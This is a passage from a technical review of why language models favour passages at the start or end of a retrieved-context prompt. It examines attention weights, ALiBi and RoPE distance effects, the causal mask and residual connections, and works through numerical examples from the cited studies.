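AttnRank gained about two points over random order on both sets of questions. Putting the most relevant passage last achieved just under half of this gain on the first set and nearly all of it on the second. Cuconasu and colleagues, who chose positions by measured accuracy instead of by attention, had found no arrangement significantly better than random.

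The attention scores help explain why the gains are small. In these short lists, the order of the passages affected attention much less than their relevance did. In random order, relevant passages received an average score of 0.0222, almost four times the 0.0058 for irrelevant ones. AttnRank raised the score for relevant passages to 0.0236 and lowered the score for irrelevant ones to 0.0050. Putting the most relevant passage last had a similar effect, with scores of 0.0234 and 0.0053.

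### What an average over heads hides

Yu and colleagues moved the requested pair through a list of 50 pairs and recorded the attention in each of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. The earlier layers attended mostly to the beginning or end of the prompt, regardless of where the requested pair was. From about layer 14 onwards, some layers followed the pair as it moved, but they gave it less attention in the middle than at either end, and this difference grew in longer prompts. Within layer 15, only some heads followed the pair.

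Averaging attention over all layers mixes heads that favour a position whatever the question with heads that respond to the question. Suppose a model with 100 heads is asked who designed a bridge. Whatever the question, 95 of the heads give passage 1 a weight of 0.010 and passage 3 a weight of 0.002. The other five respond to the question and give passage 1 a weight of 0.010 and passage 3 a weight of 0.100. The average is 0.010 for passage 1 and about 0.007 for passage 3, so passage 1 appears to be ahead even though the five heads that respond to the question give passage 3 ten times as much weight.

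Part of the U-shape in Vicuna-7B may therefore come from heads that have little to do with finding the answer. The attention explanation could still be right, because in Mistral-7B the heads that find the right item also attend to it less when it is in the middle. But the behaviour of those heads is stronger evidence than the shape of the average across heads.

The early layers are still useful for measuring positional preference, because the content of the passages affects their attention less. When Yi and colleagues used attention from different layers to decide where to put the most important passage, the earliest layers gave the best accuracy. AttnRank uses only the first layer.

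Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested how well attention predicts influence, which they define by removal. If a piece of the prompt influenced a response, hiding that piece should make the response less likely. They took 2,000 examples, hid random parts of each prompt 32 times and recorded how the probability of the model's original response changed. From this they learned a coefficient for each head:

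influence of a piece = Σ coefficient of head × attention from head to the piece, summing over all heads

On new examples, this weighted sum predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every example. Weighting all heads equally worked much worse for Phi-3.5-mini, although earlier research had found that it worked well for some models. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find an American football player's shortest field goal in a match report. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances that appeared in the answer (27, 21 and 25 yards), but the equally weighted average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

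These results count against dismissing attention weights altogether, because the weights of well-chosen heads can predict which text a response depends on. But high average attention to passage 1 doesn't by itself show that the model used it, and the average is more misleading for some models than for others.

### High weights that move little information

Even the right head's weights can mislead, because they leave out the length of the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure a token's contribution by the length of the weighted vector:

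contribution of token j = ‖weight(i, j) × f(xⱼ)‖

Here f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector after the matrix that converts the head's output back into the form of a hidden state.

A whole passage can look important only because a head gives large weights to short vectors. Suppose a head gives the full stop in passage 1 a weight of 0.30 and "Calder" 0.05, while the full stop in passage 3 gets 0.02 and "Lindqvist" 0.10. The vectors of the full stops have length 0.1 and those of the names have length 2. Counting only these tokens, passage 1 receives almost three times as much attention as passage 3 (0.35 against 0.12), but its contributions add up to 0.13, compared with about 0.20 for passage 3.

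Kobayashi and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in BERT, an older model whose tokens can attend in both directions. Full stops, commas and the special tokens that separate texts received large attention weights but contributed little, because their vectors tended to be short where their weights were large. This fits an earlier finding that changing the weights on BERT's separator tokens hardly affected its predictions. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. In one head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Attention sinks in newer models can also combine high weights with small values.

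Measuring a passage's contribution by vector length improves on using the raw attention weight, but it still describes one head's output and not the effect on the answer. A long vector may carry information unrelated to the question, and later layers may remove what it adds.

### Measuring contributions to the prediction

Other researchers estimate how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output directly, without using attention weights. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) compares these estimates for passages in different positions. When the passages were in order of relevance and the prompt mentioned the ranking, all the models relied more on the first ones. When the researchers shuffled the passages, the contributions were spread evenly over the positions, whereas Vicuna-7B's attention kept its U-shape after shuffling. Attention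 may exaggerate the influence of position, but the studies also used different models and prompts. The researchers suggest that their prompts were short enough for the models to use in full.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each word contributed to the next-word prediction at every layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. Their method, layer conductance, gradually changes an input of all-zero token vectors into the real input and adds up how much the resulting changes in each hidden state affect the model's score for the next word. The models predicted the next word from a ten-word window that moved through each text one word at a time. Every word the researchers counted therefore appeared in all ten positions, so differences between positions could not come from the words themselves. Scrambling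 a text's word order left the pattern across positions almost unchanged.

In the early layers, the last two words of a window accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total, compared with the 20% expected if all positions mattered equally. Their share rose with depth, and in the final layer almost all of the total came from the last word. The first two words had a smaller advantage, which was largest in the early layers. Their share exceeded 25% in Llama 3 8B and GPT-Neo, but the advantage remained weak in Phi-2. With 50-word windows, the researchers found the same trends and a clearer dip in the middle.

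The last word's growing share doesn't necessarily mean that deeper layers prefer recent text. The final layer's result follows from the model's design, because a model always computes its prediction from the last token's hidden state. In earlier layers, attention copies information from earlier words into that hidden state, and layer conductance then credits it to the last position. In the bridge prompt, once a head had copied "Lindqvist" from passage 3 to the end of the prompt, the measure would credit the final token, not passage 3. The method shows where the useful information is at each layer, which can differ from where it entered the prompt. Its windows are also shorter than the 100-word chunks of Lewis and colleagues, so they contain no choice between passages.

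## Positional encodings that favour nearby passages

The last passage in a prompt is usually the closest one to the token from which the model predicts its answer. An encoding that lowers the attention scores of distant tokens would therefore favour that passage, regardless of its content. ALiBi lowers these scores by design. RoPE, the more common encoding in open models, is often said to do the same, but whether it does depends on the queries and keys a model has learned.

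### ALiBi's penalty

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, introduced ALiBi to help models process texts longer than those in their training data. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m × (i − j)

The slope m differs between heads and stays fixed during training. In a layer with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256.

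Suppose that two passages each contain a name that matches the question equally well, with a score of 3 before the penalty. One name is 512 tokens before the end of the prompt and the other is 128 tokens before it. In the head with a slope of 1/256, the penalties are 2 and 0.5, which leaves scores of 1 and 2.5. If these were the only two tokens, the weights would be 0.18 and 0.82. Steeper slopes leave even less for the distant name:

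| Slope | Score, distant name | Score, near name | Weight, distant name | Weight, near name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 1/128 | −1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1/64 | −5 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The distant name can still receive more attention if it matches the question better, but its match score must be higher by more than 1.5 points in the first of these heads and more than 6 points in the third.

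Press and colleagues describe this as an "inductive bias towards recency" and credit it with better next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles. That makes sense for an article, where the next word usually depends most on the sentences just before it, but in a list of retrieved passages the answer can be anywhere.

### How RoPE turns distance into a score

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoPE, which is designed so that position affects an attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It then rotates the arrow by an angle equal to the token's position multiplied by a fixed frequency.

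Take one pair with frequency ω. The query's arrow has length a and angle α, and the key's arrow has length b and angle β. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the angles become α + iω and β + jω. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them:

ab × cos((α + iω) − (β + jω)) = ab × cos(φ + (i − j)ω), where φ = α − β

Writing s for the distance i − j and adding up all the pairs gives the score, before the division by √d:

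score(s) = Σₙ aₙbₙ × cos(φₙ + sωₙ)

The lengths and the starting angles φₙ come from the hidden states of the two tokens. Distance enters only through sωₙ. Su and colleagues set the frequencies to 10,000^(−2n/d), with n running from 0 to d/2 − 1. The fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and completes a circle about every six tokens. The slowest turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token and takes roughly 60,000 tokens to complete a circle. The base here is 10,000, and a larger base makes the slow pairs even slower. Llama 3 uses 500,000.

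A head with only two pairs shows how this works. The fast pair has a frequency of 1 and the slow pair 0.001, and all arrows have length 1. In the first three columns of results, query and key start out aligned in both pairs, so φ is 0. The last column shows the slow pair's contribution if its two arrows start out pointing in opposite directions:

| Distance in tokens | Fast pair | Slow pair | Total | Slow pair, starting opposed |
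|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 | −1.00 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.86 | −1.00 |
| 103 | −0.78 | 0.99 | 0.21 | −0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.10 | −0.54 |
| 3,000 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1.97 | 0.99 |
| 6,000 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.86 | −0.96 |

The fast pair's contribution to the score changes sign within a few tokens. The slow pair's contribution hardly changes over 100 tokens, but it reverses over 3,000 and is almost back to its starting value by 6,000. If the slow pair's query and key vectors point in opposite directions at distance zero, it raises the score as the distance grows, up to about 3,000 tokens.

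### The argument for long-term decay

Su and colleagues argued that RoPE weakens the link between tokens as they move apart. They considered this an advantage, because distant words usually have less to do with each other. The proof in *RoFormer* sets a ceiling on the size of the score:

|score(s)| ≤ maxₙ |hₙ₊₁ − hₙ| × Σₙ |Sₙ(s)|

Here hₙ combines the query's and the key's arrows for pair n before any rotation, so the first factor doesn't depend on distance. Sₙ(s) is the sum of the first n rotations, each an arrow of length 1 at angle sωₙ. At distance 0, these arrows all point the same way, so their sums are long. At larger distances, they point in different directions and partly cancel, which lowers the upper bound.

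A lower ceiling does not force down a score already beneath it. It also limits how negative a score can be. If a key matches a query badly and scores −5 nearby, a ceiling of 2 far away would raise its score to at least −2, and so increase its attention weight.

The usual demonstration of decay sets every entry of the query and the key to 1. The two vectors in each pair then start out aligned, and all the vectors have the same length, so the score is a sum of cosines that falls with distance, with some oscillation. *CoCA* (2023) proves a tighter upper bound for a modified form of attention, but only because that design keeps the two vectors in each pair aligned at the start. The decay argument therefore works best for a query and key that already match in every pair.

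### Scores that do not fall with distance

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) reject decay as the main reason RoPE works. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, they prove that for any query and any distance there is a key whose score peaks at exactly that distance.

In each pair, the key only has to start ahead of the query by the angle that the pair turns over that distance. In the two-pair example, a key that starts 500ω ahead of the query in each pair scores about 0 at a distance of 0 and reaches the maximum of 2 at a distance of 500. They also prove that if the entries of the queries and keys are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance.

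The starting angles may also matter in long prompts. Shen, Yin and colleagues, in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, found that decay becomes unreliable beyond a model's training length. Their experiments suggest this happens because many query and key arrows start more than 90 degrees apart, as in the last column of the table.

These proofs show what RoPE allows, but the vectors in a trained model are neither random nor all ones. Barbero and colleagues therefore measured the lengths of the query and key arrows in Gemma 7B, averaged over ten quotations from Shakespeare. A pair with short arrows can't add much to a score, whatever the angle between them. In every layer, the slow pairs had the longest arrows on average, and the fast pairs played a noticeable part mainly in the first and last layers.

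The heads that relied on fast pairs attended by position alone. In the first layer, one such head attended to the current token and another to the token before it. Fast pairs suit this because a shift of one token changes their angle by 57 degrees. Slow pairs are better for matching by meaning, since short distances barely affect them. One head used both position and meaning. It attended to the previous token if that was an apostrophe, as in "I'm", and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. Barbero and colleagues believe that the fast pairs detect the apostrophe and the slow pairs keep the attention on the opening marker. If so, RoPE lets this head attend by default to the most distant token.

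They also trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, with different parts of RoPE switched off. The table shows perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Encoding | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| RoPE without rotation in the slowest quarter of pairs | 4.441 | 6.442 |
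| RoPE without rotation in the fastest quarter of pairs | 4.459 | 6.468 |

The models did at least as well without rotation in the slowest pairs. Only these pairs could lower a score gradually over thousands of tokens, so the result suggests that such a decline is not what makes RoPE useful. However, the differences between the versions with RoPE are small, and the test measured next-word prediction in contexts of up to 8,000 tokens, not the use of retrieved passages.

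### What is left of the decay account

The claim that positional encodings favour nearby passages holds without qualification for ALiBi, but only in a narrower form for RoPE. If a query and key start out aligned in a slowly rotating pair of dimensions, moving them apart lowers that pair's contribution to the attention score until the pair has turned half a circle. How much this matters depends on the pair's frequency and on the size of the score.

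Over 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of Llama 2's context window, a pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token turns by 0.4 radians and loses 8% of its contribution. If the contribution was 20 points, the loss is 1.6 points, which the softmax turns into almost a fivefold difference in weight. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, the slowest pair loses about 0.003% over the same distance. Decay could therefore handicap distant passages in one model and be negligible in another, depending on which pairs each model's heads use.

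Researchers still disagree about whether to describe decay as a property of RoPE. *Beyond Real* (2025) lists long-context decay among its properties, whereas Movahedi, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Rotary Position Embedding*, treat rotation and decay as separate components and argue that a good sequence model needs both. In their theoretical study of position bias, Wu and colleagues derive a decay within individual layers for both RoPE and an ALiBi-type penalty, but the decay is much weaker for RoPE.

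In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when a preference for nearby tokens accumulates over many layers. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, an encoding shifts influence towards the end of the prompt if it never gives a distant token a larger bonus than a nearer one. ALiBi meets this requirement. RoPE adds no fixed bonus for each distance, so the proof doesn't cover it in the same way. For RoPE models, the researchers use measured attention.

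In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) identify a different problem with long distances. The combined contribution of the fast pairs behaves like random noise with an average close to zero, so it can reverse which of two keys a head scores higher. In their illustration, a query for "country" scores "France" above "chair" at distance 0, but below it when both are at some larger distance. In the bridge prompt, a head could likewise score "Lindqvist" above "Calder" in one place and below it in another. Answers would then depend on position, but irregularly, without consistently favouring the nearest passage.

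They tested remedies on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in 49 task settings. For some tasks, they weakened the fast pairs or stopped their rotation to keep preferences stable. For others, they strengthened the fast pairs to help heads tell neighbouring positions apart. Accuracy improved in 63% of the settings for Qwen and 65% for Llama, by up to 20 and 25 percentage points respectively. Each result is the best of several candidate adjustments compared on the same examples, so the gains on new questions are probably smaller. The results still show that the balance between fast and slow pairs affects what recent models can do with long prompts.

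### Shrinking the distances

If RoPE's decay hurts distant passages, making them appear closer should help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Found in the Middle*, which has the same main title as the paper by Hsieh and colleagues. They divided every position number by a ratio r before applying RoPE. With r = 2, a token 2,000 positions away gets the rotation for a distance of 1,000. In the two-pair example, this raises the slow pair's contribution from −0.42 to 0.54.

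They tested Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B on questions with ten passages, using 500 questions for each position of the gold passage. Larger ratios narrowed the gap between the best and worst positions, and average accuracy was highest at a ratio r of about 1.5. The models did best with the gold passage last when r was 0.5, which doubles all distances, and with the gold passage first when r was 1.5.

This is good evidence that RoPE affects which passages a trained model uses, and the direction of the change fits the decay account. But decay alone can't explain an advantage for the first passage, because smaller distances would only make the positions more equal. Zhang and colleagues attribute the preference for the start to the causal mask. The ratios also produce fractional positions that never occur in training, so some of the change may occur because the input is unfamiliar to the model.

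A single ratio for the whole model only shifts the bias from one end of the prompt to the other, so Ms-PoE gives each attention head its own. Some heads, such as the eighth head in layer 15 of Vicuna-7B, attended to the relevant passage wherever it was, while others attended only to the beginning and end of the prompt. To tell them apart, Ms-PoE computes, for each head, the share of tokens that receive at least three times the average attention. Heads with a high share keep a ratio close to 1 to preserve their useful behaviour, and the rest get larger ratios. The method requires no training and raised average scores on ZeroSCROLLS, a benchmark of long-text tasks, by up to 3.8 points for models from the Llama 2 generation.

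Ms-PoE does not help at every position. Wang, Xiong and colleagues later applied it to Mistral-7B with 20 passages in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025). When the gold passage came last, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.5%, as one might expect from a method that reduces the model's bias towards the end of the prompt.

### Combining several bases

Chen, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Fortify the Shortest Stave in Attention*, focused on the ripples in RoPE's scores instead of the overall decline. For a given base, they calculated where the score should peak and where it should dip as distance grows. Then they gave Llama 2 7B a list of 40 or 50 key-value pairs and placed the requested pair at the peak or the dip nearest to the middle. These are the accuracies for 50 pairs:

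| Base | Pair at a peak | Pair at a dip |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| 15,000 | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 20,000 | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| 25,000 | 59.2% | 55.6% |
| 30,000 | 51.8% | 24.4% |

Accuracy was higher at peaks than at dips for every base and both list lengths, which supports the idea that the ripples matter. But the difference was below 5 points in nine of the ten comparisons, while changing the base from 10,000 to 20,000 raised accuracy by 35 points. Weaker decay can't fully explain that gain either, because accuracy fell again with larger bases. The model was trained with a base of 10,000, and rotations too far from those in training may hurt accuracy more than weaker decay helps it.

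The Attention Buckets method runs the model six times in parallel with bases between 10,000 and 25,000, so that a position where attention dips under one base is near a peak under another. Each run gives a probability for every possible next token, and the method averages these probabilities, giving moderately more weight to runs whose top token has a higher probability. With only two runs, whose top tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the weights would be 0.60 and 0.40.

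Attention Buckets brought a 7-billion-parameter model close to GPT-4's performance at the time on ToolBench, which tests whether models can choose and call the right software tools. Chen and colleagues also report gains on question answering with retrieved texts. But averaging six predictions may help by itself, so we can't tell from these gains how much of the original problem came from dips in attention.

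### Why the first passage needs another explanation

Decay offers a plausible reason for a preference for late passages. It would also put the first passage at the greatest disadvantage, since no other passage is further from the end. Accuracy should then rise steadily from the first position to the last, and many models don't behave like that. In the tests by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, these two RoPE models did best with the gold passage first:

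| Position of the gold passage | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 57.3% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 56.9% |
| 15 | 63.9% | 57.3% |
| 20 | 64.9% | 60.9% |

Decay could explain the small rise between positions 10 and 20, but not the much larger advantage of position 1. Wang, Xiong and colleagues follow a common explanation that attributes recency to decay and primacy to attention sinks.

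ALiBi is a clearer case, because its penalty can never favour a distant token. MPT-30B-Instruct uses ALiBi, yet it showed a U-shaped curve in the test by Liu and colleagues. The gentlest slope that Press and colleagues recommend is 1/256, however many heads a layer has. If the first passage is 2,560 tokens further from the end than the last one, even a head with that slope subtracts 10 points more from the first passage's score, which reduces its weight relative to the last passage by a factor of about 22,000. A model could overcome this with very large content scores, or by passing information along in several shorter steps. Either would make the first passage usable, but the penalty doesn't explain why the first passage should do better than the middle ones.

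RoPE is more flexible, since a head can learn to favour a particular distance. But the first passage's distance from the end of the prompt varies. It may be 500 tokens in a prompt with five passages and 2,500 in one with twenty, so a head tuned to one distance would favour the first passage in some prompts and a middle passage in others. A consistent preference for the first passage requires a mechanism that distinguishes the start of the prompt at any prompt length. The causal mask does this, because the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. RoPE and the mask act together in a normal model, and separating their effects requires tests that remove attention between passages.

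## The causal mask and residual connections

The causal mask lets every token after the first passage attend to that passage and pass information from it to later tokens. The number of these indirect routes grows with each layer, which may be why so many models favour the start of a prompt. Residual connections counteract this by preserving each token's own information. In theory, the mask and residual connections can together give both ends of a prompt more influence than the middle, even in a model with random weights. Whether this makes a model answer from the first or last passage is much less certain.

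### Many routes from the first token

Take a prompt of four tokens and a model with two layers and no residual connections. Each token divides its attention evenly between itself and all earlier tokens, so the fourth token gives each of the four a weight of 1/4. Information from the first token can reach the fourth by four routes, depending on where it is after the first layer:

| Position after layer 1 | Weight in layer 1 | Weight in layer 2 | Product |
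|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.250 |
| Token 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| Token 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.083 |
| Token 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.063 |

The products for the first token add up to 0.521. The second token has three routes, worth 0.271 in total, and the third has two, worth 0.146. The fourth token can reach itself only by attending to itself in each layer, which gives 0.063. Although the fourth token attends equally to all four tokens in each layer, more than half of its final representation comes from the first.

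Researchers call this calculation attention rollout. It multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the routes:

influence of j on i = Σₖ weight₂(i, k) × weight₁(k, j), summing over all k from j to i

For deeper models, the same step repeats for each additional layer. The influences on a token always add up to 1. This simple form of rollout leaves out the feed-forward networks and the lengths of the value vectors, so it describes where information could come from but not what the model does with it.

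A token directly controls only one of these routes. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* calls all the indirect routes between two tokens the "runway". In the bridge prompt, the final token may give "Calder" in passage 1 almost no weight but still get information about Calder by attending to words in passage 4 whose hidden states already contain it. The paper also suggests that tokens in the middle may lose some of their own content because they relay so much for others. That would be a separate reason for models to miss the middle passages, but the paper's mathematical bound doesn't show how much content those tokens lose.

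### The collapse theorem

Wu and colleagues worked out what happens as the number of layers grows. They prove that in a network with a causal mask and only attention layers, the first token's share of the influence on every token approaches 1. For any other token j, the share has a ceiling that shrinks with depth:

influence of j ≤ C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

Here t counts the layers from 0, C is a constant below 1, and ε is a lower bound on the weight of every connection the mask allows. This bound exists because the softmax never gives a permitted token a weight of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues also have to assume that the query and key matrices stay below a certain size, and that repeated multiplication by the value matrices doesn't make the hidden states grow without bound.

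As we trace the influence backwards from the last token, some of it moves to earlier tokens at each layer and none can move to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so any influence that reaches it stays there, which is why the influence collapses onto that token. In the four-token example, the first token's share is 0.918 after five layers and 0.997 after ten. The meaning of the tokens affects only how quickly this happens, not the final result.

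Two related theorems cover other masks. If each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, influence still ends up at the first token of the whole prompt, but more slowly. If the first K tokens can all attend to one another, they share the influence. Wu and colleagues use these results to explain where attention sinks form.

Their analysis also helps to explain how MPT-30B-Instruct could do well with the gold passage first despite ALiBi's distance penalty. When information travels in several short steps, the penalties add up to the same total as for one long step. But a long distance can be split in many more ways than a short one. For a single slope m, Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token x positions back is, up to constant factors,

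(number of ways to split the distance x over the layers) × e^(−mx)

The first factor grows with distance and the second shrinks. Their product is largest about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back. With t = 32 and ALiBi's steep slope of 1/2, that is about 49 tokens. With the gentle slope of 1/256, it is about 8,200 tokens, so in a 4,000-token prompt the first token would have the most influence despite the penalty. Real ALiBi models mix steep and gentle slopes in every layer, so these are two extremes. Wu and colleagues find a similar trade-off for RoPE, assuming that a model uses only the slowest pairs and that queries and keys start out nearly aligned.

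Researchers tested the effect of depth on small attention-only networks. Each network saw eight labelled items and then had to give the label of a query item. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any place. The test sequences contained the same item in two places, and the researchers compared accuracy when the right label was in the earlier place and when it was in the later one. The networks favoured earlier places, and more so when they had more layers. An ALiBi-type penalty reduced this preference more than RoPE did. A U-shape appeared only in networks whose training data favoured both ends.

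Large language models have dozens of layers, but influence within them does not collapse onto the first token. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, and to Chowdhury (2026) in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Wu and colleagues identified this mismatch as an open problem. Both papers resolve it by adding the residual connections, which the theorem leaves out.

### What the residual connection preserves

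Suppose each layer now gives half the weight to a token's old hidden state and half to attention. In the four-token example with two layers, the influences of the first through fourth tokens on the last token change from 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063 to 0.255, 0.193, 0.161 and 0.391. The last token now has the most influence, the first comes second, and the two middle tokens have the least. Most of the last token's share comes from a new route that skips attention in both layers and contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

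A residual connection doesn't prevent collapse in every case, as the example shows with more layers:

| Layers | Weight on attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.129 | 0.459 |

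With ten layers and an attention weight of 0.5, the U-shape disappears and the first token dominates again. Ten layers with a weight of 0.1 give almost the same result as two layers with a weight of 0.5. In both of these settings, the attention weights add up to 1 over all layers.

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove a general version of this, under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues. If the weights on attention add up to a finite number over infinitely many layers, every token keeps some influence on itself. If the sum is infinite, all influence goes to the first token. Real models have finitely many layers, so the theorem doesn't determine what happens in any particular one. But it explains why the number of layers alone is not enough to predict collapse. A deep model in which each layer changes the hidden states only slightly may be further from collapse than a shallow one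 with large changes.

### A U-shape in an untrained network

Chowdhury derived formulas for the whole curve in long prompts. He assumes that every token spreads its attention evenly, which is roughly what happens in an untrained model, where queries and keys are random and all attention scores are close to zero. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length, and H the number of layers. Without residual connections, the influence on the last token is

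influence(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer, influence is 1 at every position, meaning it is spread evenly. With two layers, it is 4.6 for a token 1% of the way into the prompt, 0.69 halfway through and 0.11 at 90%. With four layers, the values at those positions are 16.3, 0.056 and 0.0002.

With a weight of α on attention and 1 − α on the residual connection, the formula becomes a sum over r, the number of layers in which a route goes through attention:

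influence(x) = Σᵣ C(H, r) × αʳ(1 − α)^(H−r) × (ln(1/x))^(r−1) / (r − 1)!, summing r from 1 to H

C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose those r layers. The last token gets an additional share of (1 − α)ᴴ from the route that never goes through attention. The finite-token version of the formula gives exactly the four-token values above.

The size of that additional share depends heavily on α. In a model with 24 layers, it is 0.29 if α is 0.05, but only about 0.00000006 if α is 0.5. Chowdhury treats α as a number to fit. His description of the middle of the prompt as a "dead zone" that shrinks factorially with depth holds for the first formula, but not when residual connections are included. The r = 1 term then contributes Hα(1 − α)^(H−1) at every position, and this term has no factorial to shrink it. For 24 layers and an α of 0.05, it alone is 0.37, which is low compared with an even spread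 but well above zero.

To test the theory, Chowdhury gave random weights to the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B and ran it on 2,048 tokens. He measured how much a small change to the input vector at each position changed the scores for the next token. Influence followed a lopsided U-shape, with a gradual decline from the start and a sharp peak at the last token. Ranking the positions by measured influence gave almost the same order as the theory, with a correlation of 0.99. Untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers had the same kind of curve.

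Removing RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 model made almost no difference, again with a rank correlation of 0.99. This is because a random query or key is just as random after RoPE rotates it, so no distance has an advantage.

This is good evidence that a model can have a U-shaped influence curve without RoPE or training. Chowdhury goes further and argues that changes to RoPE only treat a symptom. But the queries and keys in a trained model are not random, and the rescaling test by Zhang and colleagues showed that RoPE can matter in such a model.

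### What changes with training

Chowdhury then compared the untrained Qwen2-0.5B with the trained version on 200 texts from the Google question collection. The trained model still had a U-shape, but the peak at the last token spread over the final 10% to 15% of the text. The ratio of the highest to the lowest influence also grew from about 100 to about 1,000.

Sharp spikes had also appeared. To find out what caused them, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. In the trained model, the spikes fell where one excerpt ended and the next began, while the untrained model had none. The trained model therefore responds to changes of topic even when nothing marks them, which may be relevant to the test in which Yi and colleagues removed the boundaries between passages.

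Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training leaves the architectural U-shape in place. The comparison partly supports this, since the overall shape was there before and after training. But the valley became ten times deeper, so the untrained architecture can't account for all of its depth. Training could also independently produce a preference for both ends, and the result would look as if the original U-shape had persisted.

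He suggests why training might fail to remove the valley. Tokens in the middle have little effect on the output, so they provide a weak signal for learning to use them. When he trained a new Qwen2-0.5B for 100 steps on 50 documents, the valley became deeper relative to the peak at the end. That is very little training, and the argument also has a weakness. A transformer uses the same weights at every position and learns to predict every token in a text, so a token in the middle of the context for one prediction is the last token in the context for an earlier one. What the model learns from the earlier prediction can carry over to the later one.

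### Measuring the balance in trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues use rollout too, but they measure how much each layer of a trained model relies on attention. They compare the lengths of the hidden states before and after the attention step with the length of what attention adds:

weight on attention = (‖new‖ + ‖added‖ − ‖old‖) / (2 × ‖new‖)

Suppose the old hidden state has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 2. If the two point in the same direction, the new length is 12 and the weight on attention is 4/24, or 0.17. If they are at right angles, the new length is 10.2 and the weight is 0.11. If they point in opposite directions, the new length is 8 and the weight is 0. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) used a weight of 0.5 in every layer in an earlier version of rollout.

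In this setup, the causal mask moves influence towards the start of the prompt with every additional layer, while a stronger residual connection and a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens both move it towards the end. The proofs assume that, for any two tokens and any opening stretch of the prompt, the later token gives that stretch no more of its attention than the earlier one does. The averaged attention patterns of real models came close to meeting this condition. With ALiBi, at most one in a million comparisons violated it, and with RoPE about 0.4% did.

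They tested their predictions in 30 settings, pairing ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters with three collections of 256-token texts. For the ALiBi models, they set all content scores to zero, which left only the mask, the distance penalties and the measured weights on attention. For the RoPE models, this would also have removed the position signal, so they used the average contributions of tokens in real texts instead. They compared the predicted influence on the last token with the measured influence, which is how strongly the probability of the model's predicted next token responds to a small change in each input vector.

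Their score is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. It averaged 0.62 for rollout without residual connections, 0.60 with a fixed weight of 0.5, and 0.09 with the measured weights. The table shows some of the results for Wikipedia texts of two lengths:

| Model | Encoding | Fixed weight, 256 tokens | Measured weights, 256 tokens | Fixed weight, 2,048 tokens | Measured weights, 2,048 tokens |
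|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | ALiBi | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MPT-30B | ALiBi | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| BLOOM-176B | ALiBi | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
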